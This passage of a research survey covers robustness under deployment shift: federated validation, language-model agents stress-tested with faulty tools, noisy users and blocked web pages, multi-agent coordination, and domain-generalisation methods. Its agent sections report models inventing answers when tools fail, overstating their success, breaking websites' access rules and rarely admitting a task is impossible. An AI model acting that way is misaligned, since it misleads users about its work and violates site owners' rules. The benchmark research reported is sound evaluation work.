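FLUX, FEROMA and HERO were tested on simulated clients, and the scaling tests of FLUX and FEROMA stopped at 100 clients. In HERO's main benchmark, every client eventually receives data from every task, and all clients progress at the same speed. In a production service, some clients drop out halfway through a round or never encounter some classes. HERO therefore states that its benchmark does not replace validation in deployment. Such validation also has a selection problem, because phones that are too slow or too rarely online to take part in training will often fail to report their test results too. The average over the phones that respond will probably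 overstate how well the service works.

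## How do language-model agents cope with unreliable tools and a changing web?

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps by calling tools or using websites. Developers mostly train and test agents in settings where every tool responds and every page exists, but real tools time out, change their formats and sometimes return false data, and real pages disappear. When a tool fails during a task, the agent has to choose what to do next, and a bad choice can spoil the work already done. By contrast, a phone that drops out of federated training only leaves that round with less data.

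### The agent loop and where faults enter

Suppose the manufacturer asks an agent to find a replacement seal for a pump, check that it fits, and order two. The language model receives the request, a list of tools and the history of the task so far. It returns either a tool call, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue, or a final answer. A surrounding program carries out the call, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. In symbols, the model picks action a_t from

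a_t ~ π(· | o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t)

where each o is an observation, such as the user's message or a tool's output, and π is the policy. Because the model receives the whole history each time, false data persist. If the catalogue wrongly gives the seal's width as 40 millimetres, that figure stays in the input at every later step.

Faults can enter anywhere in this loop. The request may be vague ("the usual seal") or contradict an earlier message. The stock check may time out, the catalogue may return only the first 20 of 60 matches, and the supplier may rename a field or remove the page. The list of tools can also mislead the agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and software, where independent providers can offer different tools under the same name. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology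 Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) cites a count of 755 such collisions on the name "search".

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of fault for *AgentRobustBench*, each tied to a developer's bug report or a published study. In one report, a model copied a user's typing error into the name of a tool, which crashed the program. In another, an agent waited forever because the default settings had no time limit. They added the faults to 199 short tasks and tested 21 models, most of them small. The models had trained mostly on language and were good at repairing it, so typing errors and rephrasing lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A failed first call lowered it by about 30%, and misleading tool names or descriptions lowered it by about 40%.

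### How errors compound, and what a retry can do

If each step of an n-step task succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability p^n. At 98% per step, a 30-step task succeeds 55% of the time and a 100-step task 13% of the time.

Now let the agent repeat each failed step once. Write e for the failure rate, here 2%, and c for the share of faults that a repeat can cure, because the agent notices them and they are temporary. The repeat itself fails with probability e, so a step now fails with probability

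e(1 − c) + ce²

| Share of faults a retry can cure | Chance of completing 30 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 93% |
| All | 99% |

If every fault is temporary and independent, the first attempt and the retry both fail at only one step in 2,500. But retrying doesn't help if the supplier has removed the page. Even a small share of permanent faults soon accounts for most of the remaining failures, because retrying resolves most of the temporary ones.

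The calculation is a rough guide, since agents can sometimes undo a mistake and faults are rarely independent. A server that has just failed under heavy load will probably fail again a second later. If faults cluster in a few bad sessions, more tasks succeed at the same average failure rate, but retrying helps less in the sessions that need it. Retrying can also do harm. If the shop accepts the order for two seals but the confirmation times out, an agent that repeats the call will place a second order and end up with four seals.

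The software framework that runs a model influences how often the model retries a failed tool. *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a 2026 paper on how agents receive error messages, notes that a plug-in for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model advice, while OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message that developers can configure. A model's score when tools fail therefore depends partly on its framework.

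### Retry, switch or stop

A benchmark that injects faults at random can reward the wrong behavior, because an agent that retries blindly succeeds if the fault happens to clear, while even a sensible agent fails if it persists. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead sets in advance whether and how the agent can recover. In some tasks the original tool still works after a retry, in others the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest success is impossible and the agent should stop and report the problem. *Bench2Robust* uses the impossible tasks only for training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

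One benchmark tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks while making tools fail. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The fault rate was harsh, at 40% per call until a task had suffered five faults. But no tool failed at random more than twice in a row, so a third attempt always went through unless the tool was blocked for the whole task. An agent that recognised faults and kept retrying could have recovered from many of them. The benchmark was also lenient because calls that returned an error never took effect, so agents could repeat them without risking a double order.

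### Failures that look like success

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) concludes that agents react mainly to error messages, so they tend to miss a wrong value in the expected format. Agents treated something as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% with nothing wrong. The false alarms make the 58.8% rate less impressive. If one task in ten contains a silent fault, about four out of five warnings will come from tasks without one. A good intrusion detector can also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

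The same experiments show why recovery is hard to measure. Even without faults, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%. With timeouts, changed formats and corrupted data, recovery stayed within the ordinary variation between runs. Researchers who run each task once with a fault and once without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the fault.

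When a tool fails, an agent can admit that it lacks the answer or invent one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested this with real files, a database, a web server and a command line, using nine types of fault in 30 tasks with known answers. How agents failed depended more on the type of fault than on the model, so replacing the model may not fix the problem. The study's two language-model judges often disagreed when sorting agents' behaviour into categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they agreed more when comparing answers with the truth (0.91).

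Visible faults can cause more failures than silent ones. In *Bench2Robust*, a small model completed 33.8% of tasks with false values in tool results but only 6.2% of those with server errors. A server error always withholds something, while a false value matters only if the task depends on it. Silent faults are harder to notice, however. A manufacturer using an agent to order parts learns at once if an order fails, but may not discover that the agent ordered the wrong seal until it arrives.

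### Faults on websites

On the web, agents can fail by giving up too soon. *WAREX* (2025) used a program placed between the agent and the site to inject network and server errors into three existing benchmarks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted copies of typical sites, network errors cut success from 12.4% to 3.7% and the average number of steps from 12.6 to 3.2. A fix raised success to 7.1%. On WebVoyager, which uses real sites, network errors reduced success to 2%, and the fix restored it to 41%, within 2% of the fault-free level. On REAL, agents with the fix went back to about 19 steps per task, but success under network errors stayed near 4%, compared with 17% without faults, so longer attempts were evidently not enough. These agents often failed even without injected errors, so the relative losses are more informative than the scores.

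*StressWeb* (2026) runs each task in a clean environment and again with one part of the interaction disturbed: what the agent can observe, what its actions mean, or whether the site carries them out reliably. Researchers can then compare the runs to trace a drop in performance to its cause. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that StressWeb found these disturbances widen the gap between the success agents claim and the success they achieve.

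### AgentNoiseBench: difficult users and faulty tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *AgentNoiseBench* with noise from tools and users. They drew the kinds of noise from logs of people using agents. In the tests, users gave ambiguous or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant details, changed the subject or probed the limits of what the agent knew. Tools failed, cut off their output, or returned false, misleading or padded results. They added this noise to τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers of shops, airlines and telephone companies, and to VitaBench, which covers deliveries, shops and travel. They also added tool noise to two collections of search questions that require facts from several documents.

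A language model generated the noise by rewriting user messages and tool results according to a prompt, θ. The team searched for the prompt that solved

maximise over θ: loss of success of a reference agent, provided the task remains solvable

with a strong model such as OpenAI's o3 as the reference. They then used the same prompt for every model. The condition matters, because failing an impossible task says nothing about robustness. The maximisation matters too. It selects noise for the harm it does, so the results describe a stress test and not the losses to expect on an ordinary day.

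GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 0.81 to 0.61 under tool noise and to 0.72 under user noise. Across all models and tests, the average relative loss was 20.8%. According to Wang and colleagues, tool noise does more harm because a model can often guess what a confused customer means from its general knowledge of language, but cannot infer from that knowledge whether an order has shipped. Failed calls were the most harmful type of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful type of user noise. Most models suffered more from noise in the middle of a task than at its start or end.

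The paper also claims that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they act, are less robust in most settings. It attributes the lower robustness to these models treating noise as meaningful and building an argument around it. The table uses the paper's scores to check the first two claims, giving the average share of a model's clean score that remains under noise.

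| Test | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 62% | 69% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 87% | 90% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 74% | 79% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 79% | 83% |
| Search, tool noise | 82% | 78% |

Thinking models kept more of their score than non-thinking models in four of the five tests, though the two groups only partly overlap. Of the eight models that appear in both groups, six kept a larger share of their score with reasoning than without under tool noise on τ²-bench. In that test, models with higher clean scores also tended to keep a larger share, with a correlation of about 0.5.

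These scores do not show that reasoning makes agents less robust in general, only that it does not guarantee robustness. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 53% of its τ²-bench score under tool noise with reasoning and 55% without, but on the search tasks agents kept more of their score with reasoning on average. Many of the differences are small given that repeated runs varied by up to 0.04. The reference model, o3, kept 81% of its τ²-bench score under tool noise, the highest share of any model, so tuning the noise against such a model evidently did not make it especially hard for o3.

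### AgentHeal: when the page stays blocked

Most of these faults clear after a retry or leave the original route open. AgentHeal tests what agents do when a page stays unavailable for the whole task because the owner has removed it, requires a login or payment, or excludes automated visitors, or because the site has a lasting outage. Of its 855 tasks, 675 take place in an artificial web of 161 sites. They consist of 225 requests, each in three versions: the page works, it is blocked but a legitimate alternative exists, or it is blocked and no acceptable alternative exists. The other 180 tasks replay recorded barriers from real websites.

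When an agent cannot open a document, it should answer from a copy of the same version if one is legitimately available elsewhere. If only another version is available, such as an earlier release of a dataset, the agent may use it but must say so. If neither is available, it should name the obstacle and give no answer. If only the user can open the page, the agent should ask them to do so. An agent that breaks the site's access rules fails the task, even if its answer is correct.

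Across thirteen models, average success in the artificial web fell from 89.4% to 43.7%. Several of the models date from summer 2026 or later, but many are smaller, faster versions, so the largest models might do better. The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Success, page available | Success, page blocked | Found a legitimate source when one existed | Reported honestly when none existed | Broke access rules |
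| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.9 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6 | 55.8 | 48.7 | 78.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 99.1 | 27.1 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 70.7 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 45.3 | 9.8 |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |

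Half of the blocked tasks have no acceptable answer, so an agent that always declined and correctly named the obstacle would score 50%. Eight of the thirteen models scored lower. MiniMax 3.1 Flash had the highest score on working pages and almost the lowest on blocked ones. It found legitimate sources more often than most models, but when there were none, it seldom reported that it could not complete the task.

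Agents often accepted look-alikes, which were pages with a similar title or topic that contained a different work or had no reliable origin. For example, if a pump seal's data sheet has disappeared, the top search result may be the sheet for a similar seal with a different width. Liu and colleagues gave each look-alike its own wrong value so they could trace an answer to the page it came from. Agents also rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could provide access, and they kept trying when a task had no solution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged more than 37 steps on such tasks, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed below ten. Tasks on working pages typically took three to five steps.

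Agents succeeded more often on the real barriers, at 63.4% on average, and found a legitimate source in 70.1% of cases where one existed. The artificial web was designed with look-alikes high in its search results and acceptable sources about four steps away, so its 43.7% is probably too low an estimate for everyday use. However, agents also broke access rules more often on the real barriers, in 17.7% of tasks.

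Plain instructions helped. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the access rules and a checklist for its final report, success on blocked tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and it broke fewer rules. Running it inside Claude Code, a general-purpose agent program, raised success only to 59.8%. The checklist came from people who knew how they would grade the report, so a company writing its own might gain less. (Rules for when a system should decline to answer are a subject in themselves.)

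### Training agents on faults

Three studies from 2026 trained agents with faults, and their results depend on how closely the test resembled the training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, a paper from May, developed a method called NoisyAgent. For each training task, the agent makes many attempts, some in a clean environment and some with disturbed users or tools. The training program compares clean attempts with clean ones and noisy with noisy, so that an attempt does not earn a low mark merely for meeting worse conditions. It increases the noise only when

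success on clean attempts − success on noisy attempts < 0.05

and noisy attempts never exceed half of the total.

Mixing clean and noisy attempts during training was essential. In the delivery tasks of AgentNoiseBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 16.0% with ordinary, noise-free training, 21.5% with NoisyAgent, and only 13.25% when every training attempt was noisy. Gradually increasing the difficulty of the noise mattered much less, since the model still reached 20.0% when the difficulty was fixed from the start.

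*Bench2Robust* trained a small model on retail tasks with the same nine types of fault it used for testing. In contrast, ToolRL-DR, by Zhou and colleagues, trains on altered requests, tool lists and descriptions but never on a failed call. The table separates the gains by these two approaches. The baseline is the same training method without noise for NoisyAgent, the untrained model for *Bench2Robust*, and the same training on clean data for ToolRL-DR.

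| Training | Faults in the test | Tasks in the test | Gain under faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoisyAgent, 8 billion parameters | Mostly trained kinds | Same benchmarks as training | 3.8 points |
| NoisyAgent, 32 billion parameters | Mostly trained kinds | Same benchmarks as training | 4.7 points |
| *Bench2Robust* | Trained kinds | New retail tasks | 6.3 points |
| *Bench2Robust* | Trained kinds | Airline tasks | 2.7 points |
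| *Bench2Robust* | Trained kinds | General function calling | 1.5 points |
| ToolRL-DR | Failed calls, never trained | Other benchmarks | About 27% of the loss |

NoisyAgent also gained between one and two points on clean tasks, so training with noise did not hurt ordinary performance. But its gains under noise are mostly on the kinds of noise it was trained on. AgentNoiseBench includes a few kinds that were not in the training, such as users who change the subject, but the paper does not report results on them separately. Several researchers worked on both the benchmark and the training method. In *Bench2Robust*, the gain shrank as the tasks became less like retail, and on telephone-support tasks it was indistinguishable from random variation.

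ToolRL-DR offers the only clear evidence here of a gain on unseen faults. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training made their 3-billion-parameter model more willing to retry. Retrying works in their test because only the first call fails. It would waste steps on a page that AgentHeal keeps blocked, and Zhou and colleagues did not test lasting faults.

Notes helped more than training in *Bench2Robust*. The researchers gave the model a list of substitute tools, some rules for retrying and stopping, and an estimate for each tool and error of how often tasks had recovered. If s of n earlier tasks recovered and the estimate starts from no particular expectation, it is

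(s + 1) / (n + 2)

so three recoveries in four tasks give 67%, and thirty in forty give 74%. The notes raised success on new retail tasks from 20.1% to 36.9% without any training, and notes and training together raised it to 40.8%. The system updated its estimates after each task from the benchmark's verdict, which an agent in use would often lack. In a comparison on the full set of retail tasks, however, notes with fixed estimates still gained 14.6 points.

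The notes were most useful when the fault was obvious. On tasks with false values in tool results, they lowered success by 4.6 points, while training raised it by 10.5. A rule about what to do after an error is of little use to an agent that has not noticed the error. Someone who knows the tools also has to write the notes, so they suit a company's own systems better than the open web.

### Many agents at once

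Some tasks go to a group of agents, each of which communicates with only a few others. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested such groups on five classic problems of distributed computing, including electing exactly one leader and choosing roles so that no two neighbours have the same one. Each agent exchanges messages with its neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, then gives its answer without knowing the others'. Leader election runs for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents, so that news can cross the network and a reply can return.

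In groups of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of problems, the most of the ten models tested, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 26%, the fewest. Most models easily agreed on a common value but had trouble choosing the smallest workable set of coordinators, in which no member could be dropped without leaving a link uncovered. The researchers tested larger groups only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive model even then. Its success rate fell steadily as the group grew and was close to zero with 100 agents. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these figures are only a starting point for judging current models.

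Part of the decline is expected from group size alone, because a group succeeds only if every agent's answer fits with the others. If each agent were independently right 98% of the time, all agents in a group of 16 would be right 72% of the time, and all agents in a group of 100 only 13% of the time. A single agent taking 100 steps with the same accuracy per step would also get every step right 13% of the time.

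Transcripts showed further causes of failure. Some groups settled on a plan too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a plan without telling their neighbours. Agents generally accepted what neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network, so one agent's mistake could spread to the whole group. But agents sometimes noticed that two others had chosen conflicting roles and helped to resolve the conflict. Throughout, every message arrived on time and no agent dropped out.

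## Can training make a model robust before it is deployed?

Developers can choose how to train a model on the conditions they have recorded, although they cannot record every link, factory or broken web page in advance. Mowgli worked on more kinds of connection after training on logs from both slow and fast networks, and some agents handled faulty tools better after training with them. Other training methods pursue the same aim more systematically, but each relies on an assumption about how deployment will differ from training and fails when that assumption is wrong.

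The baseline they have to beat is ordinary training on pooled data, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Developers combine the examples from every available domain and minimise the average loss:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same mixture of domains as its training data. Even when they don't, pooling the training domains gives some protection against shortcuts, because a feature that works in one domain and fails in another reduces the average loss less than one that works in both.

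Tamang and colleagues distinguish the alternatives by the data they need from the deployment domain. Transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none.

### Reweighting the training data

Suppose the insurer's developers have obtained some unlabelled connection records from the manufacturer. Under covariate shift, only the frequencies of the records differ, and the developers can correct for this by giving each training record the weight

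w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

where the two probabilities are the record's frequencies in use and in training. This is importance weighting. Minimising the weighted average loss is then right for the manufacturer, because

Σ p_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_deploy(x) ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the expected loss on record x. The developers do not need to know either probability. They can train a second classifier to tell the two companies' records apart, using equal numbers from each. If it gives a record a probability c of coming from the manufacturer, the weight is c / (1 − c).

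The correction makes the training data less informative. Suppose machine-control traffic makes up 5% of the insurer's records and 52.5% of the manufacturer's. In a sample of 100 from the insurer, the 95 other records get a weight of 0.5 and the five control records get 10.5. A standard measure of the information left is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 100² / (95 × 0.5² + 5 × 10.5²) = 10,000 / 575 ≈ 17

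If every record's loss has the same variance, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 17 records. Five records carry more than half of the total weight, and a wrong label on one of them does 21 times as much damage as a wrong label on any other record.

Importance weighting works only if every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in training, and the labels follow the same rule in both. Mohri also assumes the second condition when correcting for a biased sample in *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides. If the insurer has no control traffic, the formula divides by zero and there are no records to emphasise. If the labelling rule differs, weighting can make matters worse. For example, large uploads at night are common at the manufacturer, where they are backups, so the insurer's few examples get heavy weights even though they are labelled as theft.

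The weights on training records also matter less for a very flexible model. Once a neural network fits every record perfectly, its loss is zero whatever the weights are, so further training won't change it, even with different weights.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, does not require a sample from the new network. The developers instead specify a set U of distributions that the model might meet, and training minimises the loss under the worst of them:

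minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ]

In the simplest version, group DRO, the set contains every mixture of known groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises that group's loss. In practice, the training program repeatedly measures each group's loss and shifts weight towards the groups with higher losses.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.60 on a minority, while model B has losses of 0.20 and 0.30.

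| Minority's share of cases | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| 25% | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 100% (worst case) | 0.600 | 0.300 |

Model A is better on average until the minority reaches 25% of cases. Group DRO always selects B, even if the minority never exceeds 5%, where B's average loss is 64% higher than A's. A smaller set can change the decision. If the developers are confident that the minority's share will stay below 20%, the worst-case average loss is 0.20 for A and 0.22 for B, so they should choose A. If they allow for 40%, the losses are 0.30 and 0.24, and B is the better choice. The set is therefore a forecast about deployment, and a cautious forecast worsens average performance whenever the shift it allows for does not occur.

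Group DRO has trouble with noisy labels. If a third group's labels are random, every model has a loss of about 0.50 on that group. A model with losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 then ties with one that has 0.45, 0.45 and 0.50, because group DRO minimizes only the highest loss. The method also does not protect against a group that nobody listed, so a detector trained for the worst of the insurer's offices may still fail on a factory floor.

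Developers without known groups can use a set that contains every distribution within some distance r of the training data. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance over which one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived upper bounds on the excess loss in deployment. Leaving out sampling error and other terms that do not depend on r, these are

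ERM: K × D

DRO: K × (distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest one in the set) + penalty(r)

where D is the distance between the training and deployment distributions and K limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves. If D is 3, a radius of 1 leaves a distance of 2, and a radius of 3 leaves none. A radius of 5 gives no further benefit, but the penalty keeps growing with r.

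Choosing r well therefore requires a rough idea of how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift is arbitrary and nothing is known about it. In their analysis, DRO is the better choice when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction. When developers know the direction but badly underestimate the size, a related method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss and minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. Li and colleagues tested both methods on simulated stock-ordering problems, which are much simpler than training a large neural network.

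### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Importance weighting and DRO set how much each example or group counts in training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between domains to identify which features a model should rely on.

The usual illustration is a set of coloured handwritten digits in two classes. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. For a model trained on the first two domains, colour is a better predictor than shape, with an average accuracy of 85%. In the third domain, a model that relies on colour alone is right 10% of the time.

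IRM learns a description φ(x) of each input, and requires that one and the same classifier w on top of it be the best possible in every training domain d:

minimise Σ_d R_d(w ∘ φ), where w also minimises R_d(w ∘ φ) in each domain separately

Here R_d is the loss in domain d. If φ keeps the colour, the best classifier is 90% confident in one training domain and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If φ keeps only the shape, the best classifier is 75% confident in every domain. The requirement therefore excludes colour, but only because colour predicts the label better in one training domain than in the other. It would not exclude a shortcut that was equally predictive in every training domain. In the industrial traffic data, for example, IRM could exclude the missing destination port as a sign of attack only if developers had a second training network where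 a missing port was a weaker sign.

Developers cannot impose the requirement exactly on a neural network, so they add a penalty for violating it and choose the penalty's strength. The results have been poor. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that IRM scored 21.5% on the domain where colour reverses, compared with 21.1% for ERM and the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's own method scored 59.9%.

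Part of the difficulty is choosing the settings. Developers normally keep the version that scores highest on held-out data from the training domains, where a model that uses colour beats one that uses shape. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of choosing settings. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy over the three coloured domains and ERM 52.0%. With settings chosen on examples from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could evidently learn to use shape, but developers without labels from the new domain had no good way to tell which version had done so.

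Other methods try to make the features look alike in every domain. CORAL matches their means and covariances. DANN trains a classifier to guess the domain from the features and trains the feature extractor to prevent this. Such matching is harmful when classes occur at different rates in different domains. Suppose attacks make up 50% of the records in one training network and 1% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the detector flags the same share of records in both. Its error rate in each network is at least the gap between that share and the true share of attacks, so the two error rates add up to at least 49 percentage points.

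*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a more general explanation for disappointing results. Adding any penalty to the training loss can leave that loss higher than it needs to be, which may hurt performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The paper proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the training loss.

### A limit on what unlabelled data can guarantee

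Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that explains why matching inputs is not enough. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method can produce, S the training domain and T the deployment domain. With enough data to ignore sampling error, every classifier h in H satisfies

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently classifiers can behave on training and deployment inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. Its definition doesn't use true labels, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled records, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The divergence is larger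 when the domains are easier to tell apart.

The remaining term, λ, is the combined error of the best classifier for both domains together:

λ = min over h in H of [ error_S(h) + error_T(h) ]

The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h*. In deployment, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d(S, T), that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in training, which is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

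Suppose the manufacturer's traffic looks exactly like the insurer's, so the divergence is zero, but 10% of records have the opposite label. Any classifier misclassifies each of those records at one of the two companies, so λ is at least 10%. A classifier that is perfect at the insurer has an error of 10% at the manufacturer, the most the bound allows if λ is exactly 10%. More unlabelled records would not change or reveal this number, because it depends on the manufacturer's labels.

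Matching features can reduce the divergence while raising λ. In the example with attack shares of 50% and 1%, perfect matching makes the divergence zero, but every classifier that uses the matched features has a combined error of at least 49 percentage points. The total is only an upper limit, so a model can do much better if the inputs that differ happen to be easy.

A small labelled sample from the manufacturer would help. Ben-David and colleagues consider training on a mixture that gives weight α to the error on such a sample and 1 − α to the error on the old data. The mixed error then differs from the manufacturer's true error by at most

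(1 − α) × [ ½ d(S, T) + λ ]

so a larger α reduces the influence of both terms. But if the sample is small, a large α also makes the model depend on a few noisy examples.

Another way to reduce λ is to tell the model which domain it is in. A single classifier can treat a night-time upload as theft at the insurer and as a backup at the manufacturer if it also receives a description of the company. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested this idea on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using short descriptions such as "a pencil sketch". Models given these descriptions usually did better than those given ordinary pooled training, but the gain was marginal or had levelled off for the largest pre-trained models.

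### Varying the training conditions

Developers can also change the training examples instead of adding a penalty. Augmentation applies random changes that should not affect the label, such as cropping a picture or altering its colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as "feature removal", since a model cannot rely on a feature that changes at random. Recolouring the digits at random would solve the coloured-digits problem, but the researchers ruled this out in their own test because they knew the right answer in advance. NoisyAgent applied much the same idea to whole tasks by adding disturbances to the users and tools that agents trained with.

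The method works only if the developer knows which features are shortcuts and can vary them without destroying useful information. Randomising the time-to-live of every training record would remove one known shortcut. Randomising packet timing might hide another, but it would also hide the regular intervals at which some malware contacts its controller.

In a simulator, developers can vary the environment as well. Domain randomisation draws new settings ξ, such as link speed or delay, for each training episode and maximises the average reward J:

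maximise over π: E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

Remy's generalist table came from this kind of training, and it gave up some performance at a single link speed to do better across a range. Robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense maximises the reward in the worst environment of a chosen set, as DRO does for prediction:

maximise over π: min over P in the set of J(π, P)

Some methods approximate this by training an adversary that disturbs the policy's observations or pushes a simulated robot where it is weakest. None of this training corrects a mistake that every simulated environment shares. For example, replaying traces at a thousand different speeds does not teach a policy how a connection responds to larger requests.

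Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones in RobustRLlib, a benchmark of simulated control tasks such as walking, grasping, navigation and driving. They trained each policy, froze it, and tested it under 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale that sets two reference scores for each task at 0 and 100. Both groups got worse as the shifts grew. Some of the lead may come from stronger underlying learning algorithms, since the two groups use them in different proportions.

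The type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. Domain randomisation, designed for changes in physics, also did best when commands took effect late. A method that trains against disturbed observations also did best when actions were disturbed. Methods that learned only from recorded data mostly performed about as well as the standard algorithms they were built on, perhaps because the recordings did not contain the disturbances used in the test.

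Delays were especially damaging in one walking task, where they reduced the score by about two-thirds. When Chen and colleagues combined several shifts, the strongest methods they tried fell below half of their undisturbed scores. A method could also earn a high average reward while behaving unsafely. On a simulated robot arm that opened a drawer, domain randomisation and a method designed for safety both scored 99.6%, but domain randomisation kept the arm within its joint limits in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for the safety method. All of these tasks involve controlling machines, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about bitrate or congestion control.

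### Specialised methods against tuned ordinary training

The standard comparison of methods for prediction began with DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image collections, holding out one domain at a time. The table shows average accuracy in per cent under three ways of choosing each method's settings.

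| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen by hiding one training domain at a time | Chosen on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Best of all nine | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their ERM baseline, which also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, to a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning. They leave open whether specialised methods can work. They also doubt that all of the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally label some cartoons to train on.

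Newer results are slightly more favourable to specialised methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on four of the DomainBed collections. With the same kind of network, ERM averaged 59.8% accuracy, IRM 52.2% and CORAL 58.1%. SAGM, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reached 61.9%. Ordinary training of a newer type of network also reached 61.9%, although its accuracy on wildlife photographs fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

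Comparisons across papers need care because results for the same method can differ. On the same four collections, IRM averages nearly 59% in the DomainBed figures, over six points more than in the 2026 table, while ERM's two averages differ by less than one point. How well researchers implement and tune a method can therefore matter more than the differences between many of the methods.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, controlled for this by tuning every method in the same way. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight methods for models that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. The table shows average percentage accuracy on unseen domains, except in the right-hand column, where the model was trained on the test domain.

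| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
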